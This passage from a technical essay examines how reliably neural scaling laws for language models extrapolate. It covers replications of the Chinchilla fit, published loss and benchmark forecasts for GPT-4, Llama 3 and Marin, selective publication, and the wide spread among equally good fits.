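A single set of runs can support quite different projections. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed theirs in three ways and got exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They called these results comparable, which is fair inside the fitted range. For a model with 400 million parameters, the three methods put the optimal number of training tokens between 7.7 and 9.2 billion. For one with 10 trillion parameters, they put it at 216 trillion, 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion, a more than sixfold difference. The third method was the outlier, and the later refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* brought it into line with the other two. Without that refit, readers would have had no easy way to choose between the forecasts.

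Other published fits are often impossible to check like this. Li and colleagues found that 45 of their 51 papers gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or saved models behind the fit. Fifteen papers did not describe how parameters or compute were counted, the detail that caused so much trouble in the Kaplan case. Among papers that reported the number of data points behind each fit, the number ranged from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. The widely quoted formula has five constants to estimate, so it can fit a handful of points very well without giving much evidence that it is correct.

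Li and colleagues also found no consensus among the people who fit scaling laws on how many orders of magnitude a law can be accurately extrapolated, or on how wide a range of compute the runs should cover.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) made a broader comparison in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected results for 485 published models from more than 40 families, where a family is a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, all with the Chinchilla formula, and found that all five constants, including the exponents, often differed greatly between families.

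Short projections can be accurate even with constants borrowed from another study. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from an earlier study and estimated only the rest from each new family. For OLMo, a family of openly published models, they used partly trained 1-billion-parameter models to predict the loss of a model seven times larger to within 1%. For OPT, a family from Meta, they predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model with an error of 15% from models with up to 30 billion parameters. The error rose to 37% when they used only models with up to 8.7 billion, a twentyfold difference in size. Borrowed constants can therefore fail over larger increases in size, although these are different families and OPT may simply be an unusual one.

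Constants can vary so much without spoiling the predictions because they compensate for one another. A higher floor with a steeper exponent gives almost the same losses near the data as a lower floor with a shallower exponent, but the two curves separate further out. Choshen and colleagues suspect that the formula's five constants amount to fewer than five real degrees of freedom.

These laws can also be tested only so precisely. Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best one can typically expect, since retraining the same design from a different random starting point can change the loss by up to 3.5%. For a model like Chinchilla, 4% is 0.08 nats, which is more than the formula predicts the loss would fall if compute increased a hundredfold from 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Differences within one carefully controlled setup can be smaller (Kaplan and colleagues put theirs at roughly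 0.02 nats), but pooling models from many teams won't reveal small departures from the curve.

More recent work has reopened the question of which formula to use. The effects of model size and data interact in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but add up in the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula with one that combines Chinchilla's exponents with an interaction like Kaplan's. Both fit a collection of training results called Farseer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.995 for the additive formula and 0.998 for the new one. But for models larger than those used in the fit, the additive formula's prediction error was three times the new formula's, and for larger datasets it was more than twice as large.

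But on the most distant runs, the interacting and additive formulas had nearly equal errors, and a modified version of the additive formula did better than either. When the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the plain additive formula was about six times worse on those distant runs. Which formula extrapolates best seems to depend on which runs are available, and a high R² doesn't help in choosing between them.

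### How many independent observations?

The table below lists estimates of the exponent for compute-optimal model size, including those from two studies that Porian and colleagues discuss. One is by Henighan and colleagues (2020), who studied other kinds of data besides language, and the other is by the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024).

| Study | Data | Parameters counted | Exponent for model size |
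|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2 | without embeddings | 0.73 (0.88 before correction) |
| Henighan and colleagues | images and other data | without embeddings | about 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | MassiveText | all | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | C4 (web pages) | all | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | GitHub (code) | all | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek | its main dataset | without embeddings | close to 0.5 |
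| DeepSeek | OpenWebText2 | without embeddings | 0.58 |
| Pearce and Song | BookCorpus | all | 0.49 |
| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | all but input embeddings | 0.50 |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | all but input embeddings | 0.52 |

By 2020, the two studies in the first two rows had found roughly the same exponent using very different data. But Jared Kaplan and Tom Henighan worked on both, and according to Porian and colleagues, the second study had the same faults in its compute count and warmup as the first. When Porian and colleagues put those faults back into their own tuned setup, they got an exponent of 0.72. The agreement between the two studies was therefore evidence of a shared method at least as much as of a fact about neural networks. It is still unknown whether the later exponent of 0.5 holds for images.

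The remaining rows are better evidence because they come from several teams and the estimates lie between 0.46 and 0.58, but they aren't fully independent either. Nearly all the models are transformers, and most of the text comes from the web. Hoffmann and colleagues' three datasets overlap, since MassiveText contains C4 and GitHub code. Porian and colleagues describe RefinedWeb as similar to the web pages that made up about half of MassiveText. DeepSeek and Porian's team also used Hoffmann and colleagues' method of comparing models of different sizes at the same compute. Pearce and Song's main analysis starts from the Chinchilla formula, so it can explain the disagreement but isn't new evidence for the formula.

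Porian and colleagues come closest to a proper replication, with their own code, data and runs. Two things weaken it a little. They tuned their settings on models trained at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, though they considered this and found it unlikely to change the result much. They also knew which exponent they were trying to reach, and researchers in that position tend to stop looking for errors once they reach it.

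The training text can also affect the exponent. DeepSeek and Porian and colleagues both used OpenWebText2 and got exponents of 0.58 and 0.52, respectively. DeepSeek attributed its higher exponent to the quality of the dataset. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute involved. Over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the two exponents imply models 54 and 36 times larger, a modest difference. Getting the split slightly wrong also adds little compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

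Even if all the transformer studies count as one observation, it is a solid one. For transformers trained mainly on web text with reasonable settings, loss falls smoothly as compute rises to a few times 10^21 FLOP, and model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates. The work of Banko and Brill and of Hestness and colleagues, which covers other tasks and predates large transformers, supports the general shape but not the particular exponents. Kaplan and colleagues found that model size should grow faster than data, and noted that Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite. A different architecture can also change the exponent for model size substantially. Porian and colleagues cite a figure of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a much simpler kind of network.

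The shape is therefore more stable than the exponents, but less stable than the number of papers suggests. Most researchers choose a power law before fitting, so 45 papers with quantified laws are not 45 tests of whether another curve would fit better. Choshen and colleagues likewise used the Chinchilla formula for every model family. Porian and colleagues provide a more demanding test. A power law with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned models, including one trained with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, but poorly for their badly tuned ones. A smooth, predictable curve may therefore depend on good training settings at every scale, and a developer can't assume it will have those for models much larger than any it has tuned.

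Estimates disagree more about the exponent for loss against compute, which matters most for long projections. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of about 0.05 was fitted to the whole loss, without a floor, so it isn't comparable with the later ones. Pearce and Song showed that most of this gap, too, comes from how parameters were counted, the small models and the missing floor. For reducible loss, they derive an exponent of 0.155 from Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and 0.178 from the refitted ones, while Porian and colleagues got about 0.1 with smaller models and a constant learning rate. With these exponents, a 1,000-fold increase in compute leaves 34%, 29% and 50% of the reducible loss, respectively, and a million-fold increase leaves 12%, 9% and 25%. The comparison is inexact because the text and the floors differ between studies, although the first two exponents come from the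 same training runs.

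## How well have scaling laws predicted larger models?

A scaling law can fit its data almost perfectly and still be misleading, as Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size was. A harder test is to forecast the result for a model larger than any used in the fit, then train that model. Developers have published several such forecasts, and most were close. The forecasts extrapolate by roughly one to four orders of magnitude in compute, but the developers gave no numerical error for the longest extrapolations.

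### Judging a law by its forecasts

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error beyond the fitted data. Their main example was an image model whose error rate fell as it trained on more pictures. They fitted power laws with an error floor to results from up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents anywhere from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly overlapped over that range, because the other constants could compensate. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but an exponent of −0.40 best predicted the results from one to two billion examples, which the fit had not used. With a thousand times more data, the error above the floor would fall to 19% of its original value if the exponent were −0.24, and to 6% if it were −0.40.

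They also proposed a more flexible formula:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_x - \varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_x)^{\alpha}} = \beta x^{c}$$

Here ε_x is the error after x examples, ε_0 is the error from random guessing, and ε_∞ is the error floor. When α is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. When α is positive, the error can stay near the guessing level before it follows a power law, so the earliest points distort the fit less.

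To compare formulas, they released a benchmark of 90 tasks (the counts they give by domain add up to 92). Most were image classification, and the rest were translation, language modelling and a few language tests. They fitted each formula to the lower half of a curve and tested it on the upper half. The flexible formula predicted best in more than 70% of the image tasks. In language modelling, it did about as well as the ordinary power law with a floor. Leaving the floor out of the power law made the error 9 to 25 times larger there, but on the language tests, adding a floor didn't help.

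The benchmark shows why forecasts should be checked against held-out data, but it is weak evidence that long extrapolations can be trusted. It splits each curve at its midpoint, so a forecast reaches only twice as far as the fitted data, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. The held-out points also stop being an independent test of an exponent once someone has chosen that exponent because it predicts them.

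Even modest extrapolation can noticeably increase the error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error rose from about 5% on the smaller models to about 8% on the larger ones. The paper describes this as transferring "cleanly", and the test was difficult because many runs repeated the same text up to 64 times. But for a model at Chinchilla's loss, an 8% error would be about 0.15 nats, which is more than the reduction in loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

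### Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama 3

Chinchilla tested a forecast of the best model size for a given compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP used for Gopher, a jump of 2.3 orders of magnitude. They estimated that the best model for this budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion, then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. These results confirmed that the smaller model would be better, but they don't give a percentage error because Chinchilla was compared with Gopher, not with a forecast of its own loss.

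Some of the improvement also came from changes unrelated to model size. Chinchilla used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and stored a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Chinchilla's result also could not show which size between 40 and 70 billion parameters was best. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have a loss only 0.006 nats lower than Chinchilla's, a difference that would be very hard to measure. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had just two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

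OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training set. OpenAI says the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and a chart shows GPT-4 very close to the fitted line, but the report gives no figure for the error.

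This was a demanding test. If reducible loss on code falls as fast as it does in the Chinchilla formula, 10,000 times as much compute removes about three quarters of it, so a curve with the wrong slope or floor could easily have missed the result. However, OpenAI's smaller models covered a wide range of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the full range of the chart at about ten orders of magnitude. The extrapolation covers four of them, which leaves about six for the fit.

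OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, using the relation

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

The logarithm of the pass rate shows progress that an ordinary score would hide. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 still fails almost every time, but its pass rate has risen tenfold. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It made its forecasts using only information available before training and registered them before training ended. The registration was internal, so outsiders learned of the forecasts and the results at the same time. The report charts the third-easiest group,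 where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a scaling law fitted to training runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The flagship model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs. For that budget, the law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained no other models with the same budget for comparison, so the predicted optimum was not really tested.

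Meta's token forecast shows how sensitive long extrapolations are to small changes in the exponent. The paper gives the best number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, but these constants yield only about 10.5 trillion for the flagship's compute. An exponent of 0.538 would give 16.8 trillion, 60% more, so Meta presumably used more digits than it printed. Meta also found that at large budgets the loss changes little near the best model size, so a mistake of this kind may raise the loss only slightly.

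Meta also forecast its flagship model's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions, in two steps. First, it fitted a line relating training compute to the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answers. Then it fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast was only slightly lower than the flagship's actual score.

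This forecast was easier than a jump of 3.6 orders of magnitude suggests. Meta fitted the second curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about 1/50 of the flagship's compute. The benchmark was also nearly too easy for the flagship, which scored 96.9% after further training. The second curve is S-shaped, so near its top even a large error in the first step barely changes the predicted score.

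### Forecasts with published errors

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, worked with smaller models but reported their errors in detail. They fitted a loss formula to five runs, with models of up to 411 million parameters, and used it to predict the loss of two models that needed roughly 300 times as much compute. One had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 32 times as many tokens per parameter. The predicted loss was off by 0.7% for both models.

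An error given as a percentage of the total loss makes a forecast look better than it is, because most of that loss is a floor that scaling cannot reduce. For Chinchilla, an error of 0.7% would be 0.014 nats, or 5.5% of the reducible loss. The forecast is still good, and it shows that the law can work for models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as many developers now do.

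Gadre and colleagues then predicted the average error on 17 tasks from the loss, L, with the formula

$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$$

where ε is the error that a very poor model would approach. For this they added a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit, which shortened the jump to a factor of about 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed by only 0.05%, in relative terms, when the training text came from a public dataset called RedPajama. With two other datasets it missed by 0.14% and 2.94%, so the 0.05% probably owed something to luck. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the 0.05% became 10.64%. Averaging helped a great deal too, since errors on single tasks reached 82%.

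Other work also suggests that benchmark forecasts need larger models in the fit than loss forecasts do. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average, but for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. It also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found benchmarks fairly predictable once models had made some progress on them. When scores rise steeply with scale, low-scoring models are a poor basis for predicting the scores of much larger ones.

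The best-documented loss forecasts come from Marin, a project that registers its forecasts in advance and releases its trained models, so outsiders can measure their losses. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a description of one of these models, Marin used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the loss of a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOP, and the forecast was within 0.2%. Marin also used several random starting points and trained models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP that it kept out of the fit, which gave it the intermediate tests that Hoffmann and colleagues lacked.

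Marin made a second forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before the run finished. The actual loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

*Meta Models* (2026) forecasts a still larger Marin run, which trains a model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used per token. On 25 August 2026, after 3.84% of the training, the researchers froze a forecast for the rest so that they could compare it with later measurements. They included a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, which makes it much easier to tell whether the forecast failed. They also compare the forecast with Marin's official scaling law. Both use the same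 four smaller runs, but the forecast also uses five early measurements from the large run itself, which makes it a slightly easier test than a pure extrapolation.

The table compares the completed tests. A jump of 2 means the target used 100 times the compute of the runs the forecast was based on.

| Target | Quantity forecast | Jump (orders of magnitude) | Reported error | Advance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
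| Chinchilla | best model size | 2.3 | none given, but it beat Gopher | published with the result |
| GPT-4 | loss on internal code | 4 | "high accuracy", no figure | made just after training began, published with the result |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval pass rates | 3 | accurate except on the easiest group, no figure | registered internally |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | ARC Challenge score | 3.6 | slight underestimate, no figure | none reported |
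| Models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters | loss | about 2.5 | 0.7% | none reported |
| Model with 6.9 billion parameters | average error on 17 tasks | 1.3 | 0.05% to 2.94%, depending on the dataset | none reported |
| Marin's Delphi, 25 billion parameters | loss | 2.5 | 0.2% | registered before the result |

### Which forecasts get published?

The table is better evidence of how accurate forecasts can be than of how accurate they usually are, because developers have little reason to publish a forecast that fails. If GPT-4 had not matched its forecast, OpenAI could have left the section on prediction out of its report, and nobody outside the company would have known. Meta shows the result for only one benchmark. Choshen and colleagues tried to predict the performance of many published model families after the fact, so they could not choose a flattering case, and their errors were far larger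 for some families than for others.

Researchers also choose which runs to fit. Gadre and colleagues began with 435 small models, kept only those that performed best for their compute, and removed a group that didn't follow the trend. They then chose four configurations that closely tracked the rest. They used 17 tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) discarded runs that were unfinished or unstable, or that ended with a loss more than 0.3 nats above the best for the same model size and amount of text.

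This filtering is reasonable because a crashed run reveals little about what a larger model can achieve, but it means the laws describe only training that goes well. OpenAI states this assumption when it writes that power laws approximate the loss of "properly-trained" models. The qualification makes the laws difficult to refute, because a developer can always blame a disappointing run on poor training. A real test requires forecasters to define proper training in advance.

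Developers also adjust their methods as they scale up. For example, Meta changed the learning rate with model size and the batch size with compute. If a large run falls behind its forecast, engineers can look for a fault, fix it and resume from an earlier point. The final loss may then match the forecast partly because people worked until it did. Developers can still use the forecast as a target, but a match reached this way is weaker evidence about a run ten thousand times larger, because nobody knows whether engineers could still find the fixes at that scale.

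### What do the largest models show?

For models larger than GPT-4 and Llama 3, most of the public evidence is indirect. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. These reports covered abilities and expectations but gave no measured loss to compare with a forecast, so they can't show that loss departed from the predicted curve.

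A scaling law would also predict a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, calling it its largest model. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 30%. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which would lower the reducible loss by almost half. The actual gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was probably larger, because GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. Orion could therefore have matched its loss forecast exactly and still disappointed people who expected as large an improvement as GPT-4 had been.

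When GPT-4.5 was released, smaller models with extra training in reasoning were already better at mathematics. That made GPT-4.5 hard to justify as a product, but the comparison is between two ways of spending money, so we can't tell from it whether the larger pretraining run worked as planned.

GPT-5 is even weaker evidence about scaling up. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into additional training of a smaller model. If that is right, GPT-5 can't be used to test what happens when pretraining compute grows, although people cited its lukewarm reception as proof that scaling had failed and its better scores as proof that scaling had worked. OpenAI's choice does suggest that in 2025 the company expected more improvement per dollar from additional training than from a larger pretraining run.

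Developers' statements about whether scaling still works differ. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 partly to better pretraining and said he saw no walls ahead. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing company, said the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview that pretraining was still bringing gains. All three have a financial stake in whether scaling continues to work. "Better pretraining" can also mean better text or a better model design rather than a larger training run.

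When a developer discloses neither loss nor compute, outsiders can test very little. They can estimate compute from the hardware and the length of training, but a threefold error changes the predicted reducible loss by about 18%. To measure the loss, they need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which a developer can withhold. They also need text the model has not seen, and they have to express the loss in a unit that doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, such as bits per byte. Training after pretraining also changes the probabilities. Benchmark scores are easy to obtain, but they combine the effect of pretraining with everything the developer did afterwards.

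Before a training run, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a file containing its forecast. After the run, it could release the file and the measured loss. The fingerprint would prove that the forecast had not changed, without revealing the developer's plans in advance. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register more predictions before large training runs and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field".

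### The longest verified jump

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the longest successful extrapolation reported, at four orders of magnitude of compute. The evidence for it is OpenAI's own chart, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the model's parameters nor the internal code on which the loss was measured. The longest extrapolation with an advance forecast, a stated numerical error and publicly available models is Marin's, at 2.5 orders of magnitude. Its largest model used 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used for Chinchilla four years earlier.

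## Can the data show whether the curve bends further out?

The successful forecasts reached two to four orders of magnitude beyond the runs they were fitted to. Nobody has measured anything further out, so a projection there depends entirely on the fitted curve. The existing runs constrain that curve well near the data but poorly far from it, mainly because different combinations of the floor and the exponents fit the runs almost equally well. Better fitting methods can show how large the resulting uncertainty is, but they can't rule out a bend that begins beyond the largest run.

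### Three floors from one set of runs

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the original fit of the Chinchilla formula. They recovered the data from a published chart, reading each run's model size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. This gave them 245 of the 400 or more runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and very little training text for their model size. Fitting the formula to the other 240 gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

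In the new fit, the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82 nats and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. Rounding explains some of the mismatch between the published formula and the data. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the data exponent as 0.28, but their paper's source files contain 0.2849, and the rounding raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even the unrounded constants fit the recovered data significantly worse than the new ones.

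The table compares losses calculated from three sets of constants. The first column uses the unrounded published values, the second uses the refit to 240 runs, and the third uses a refit to all 245, which has a floor of 1.89.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Published | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
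| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10^29 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.90 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, all three fits agree to the second decimal place. At Chinchilla's size, the published law and the 240-run refit differ by 0.05 nats (0.04 with the rounded constants). At a million times Chinchilla's compute, they differ by 0.11 nats. The published law predicts that this increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.20 nats, and the refit predicts 0.14. The 0.11-nat gap is more than half of the improvement predicted by the published law and about three quarters of that predicted by the refit. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the published law predicts a loss of 1.81, which is below the refit's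 floor. If the refit is right, no model can reach that loss at any scale.

The recovered data favour the refit over the published constants. It is harder to choose between the two refits, because they differ only in whether they include five of the 245 runs. Leaving those runs out is reasonable, since all five used far less text per parameter than anyone would now use. But excluding them moved the floor by 0.07 nats, more than twice the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for it. In the bottom row, the main refit leaves only 0.013 nats of reducible loss, which is less than half the standard error of its floor.

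Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. They got it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random samples of the runs and seeing how much the constants vary. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that the original interval would have required about 600,000 runs, since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs.

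One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then traced the problem to their program, which averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. This made the optimiser stop before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were. Once this is corrected, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

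### How much compute separates equally good fits?

Where the curve is nearly flat, a gap of a few hundredths of a nat corresponds to a very large difference in compute. According to the 240-run refit, a developer needs 100 times Chinchilla's compute to reach a loss of 1.886 nats. According to the published constants, the developer needs only about 3 times Chinchilla's compute, so the two budgets differ by a factor of 34.

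Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions can differ among equally good fits to four real sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and the runs behind Llama 3. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method, which starts from many guesses at the constants, improves each guess step by step, and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and up to 146 for another.

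Some of that spread came from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, and when a fit is poor, many other curves fit the data at least as well. So Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial dataset and considered only fits within 1% of the optimum. Two of these still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed for the same loss. A 1% difference in fitting error is far too small a basis for choosing between curves. If the error were a sum of squares over 50 runs with ordinary random noise, the better curve would be only about 1.3 times as likely as the other.

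They used a method called branch and bound to find how widely the predictions of good fits can vary. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses. Within any block of possible constants, the predictions are therefore lowest where every constant is smallest and highest where every constant is largest. If even the most favourable combination of predictions within that range misses the data too badly, the program can discard the whole block without checking the constants inside it. Otherwise it cuts the block in half and repeats the test on each half. This gives a range guaranteed to contain the forecasts of all nearly optimal fits whose constants lie within broad limits.

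Developers should publish such a range instead of a single curve. But the range covers only versions of the Chinchilla formula, so the true loss could fall outside it if the formula is wrong.

### Which runs control the forecast?

If the floor were known, fitting the curve would amount to drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the reducible losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out how an error in one run then affects the forecast. For K runs at equally spaced scales, numbered from 1 to K, the weight of run j in a forecast i steps beyond the last one is

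$$w_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(K+i-\bar{j})(j-\bar{j})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(k-\bar{j})^2},$$

where j̄ is the middle of the range.

Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and forecasts the loss of a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest. A 1% error in the largest model's reducible loss changes the forecast by 1.4%, while the same error in the middle model's changes it by only 0.2%. If the smallest model's reducible loss is 1% too high, the forecast will be 1% too low. Mistakes in training small models can therefore tilt the whole line, as happened with Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size.

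An error in the floor matters more because it affects the runs unequally. Setting the floor 0.03 nats too high lowers the estimate of a 1-nat reducible loss by 3%, but that of a 0.3-nat loss by 10%. The largest runs therefore seem to have improved more than they did, which makes the fitted exponent too steep. Far beyond the data, the predicted reducible loss soon approaches zero, and the forecast levels off at a floor that is too high.

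More runs of the same kind won't necessarily help. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D is always 20N, and both penalty terms in the Chinchilla formula depend on N alone. This makes it hard to tell how much of the loss comes from model size and how much from a shortage of text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to two sets of runs on Wikipedia that differed in how they varied this ratio. The constant A came out at about 4.3 million for one set and 239 for the other. A forecast for a large model at the usual ratio may still be accurate, but a forecast for a small model trained on a huge amount of text, which is what many developers now build, is much less trustworthy.

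*ScAn-Bench* (2026) also found that the five-constant formula consistently extrapolated loss better than a pure power law. However, it found that the best model size derived from the formula was "highly brittle" when the data did not determine the constants precisely, because that size depends on the constants' exact ratios.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that the advice on dividing compute between model size and training data held up. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained models of many sizes at each compute budget, which is the right design for that question. The design is less useful for estimating the loss floor, because none of their runs came near it.

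### Is the formula itself right?

A range of constants is only useful if the formula has the right shape, and a good power-law fit is weak evidence that it does. Statisticians learned this from studying the sizes of things such as earthquakes and cities. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman argued that a straight line on log-log axes isn't enough, and that researchers should also test whether the data could plausibly have come from a power law and compare it with rival distributions. The same general standard applies to scaling laws, and most scaling studies don't meet it. The tests themselves would need adapting, because a scaling law is a regression curve relating loss to resources, not a probability distribution.

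*On the origin of neural scaling laws* makes one of the few direct comparisons, testing the Chinchilla formula on the 245 recovered runs against a small neural network and kernel regression, which predicts each point from others near it. On runs left out of the fit, both of these flexible methods had little more than half the formula's average squared error, so the formula misses some real structure even inside the range of the data. That structure seems to matter little for deciding how to divide compute, since the flexible methods led to a similar division. But they can't replace the formula further out, because their accuracy depends on having runs nearby.

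Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a possible departure themselves. They took the runs with the lowest loss for their compute and fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds. The lines had different slopes, so projections from small models differed from projections from large ones. The different slopes alone are not surprising, since any curve with a floor bends on log-log axes.

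They also found that the logarithm of the best model size rose slightly more slowly with the logarithm of compute at high compute budgets, whereas their formula requires a straight line. They left this curvature out of the formula and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

The curvature could be real, or it could come from the analysis. The second of the Chinchilla paper's three methods finds the best model size for each compute budget by fitting a parabola to the losses of models of different sizes and taking its lowest point. A parabola is symmetric, but the curve given by the Chinchilla formula is not unless its two exponents are equal, so the parabola's lowest point can miss the true one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases from this method and traces errors in extrapolation to the choice of model sizes at each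 budget. It reports signs of the same problem in prominent studies, but says the effect on them is difficult to quantify. With only a few budgets, spanning less than three orders of magnitude, researchers can't easily tell whether a small bend is real or the result of a small bias.

### The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

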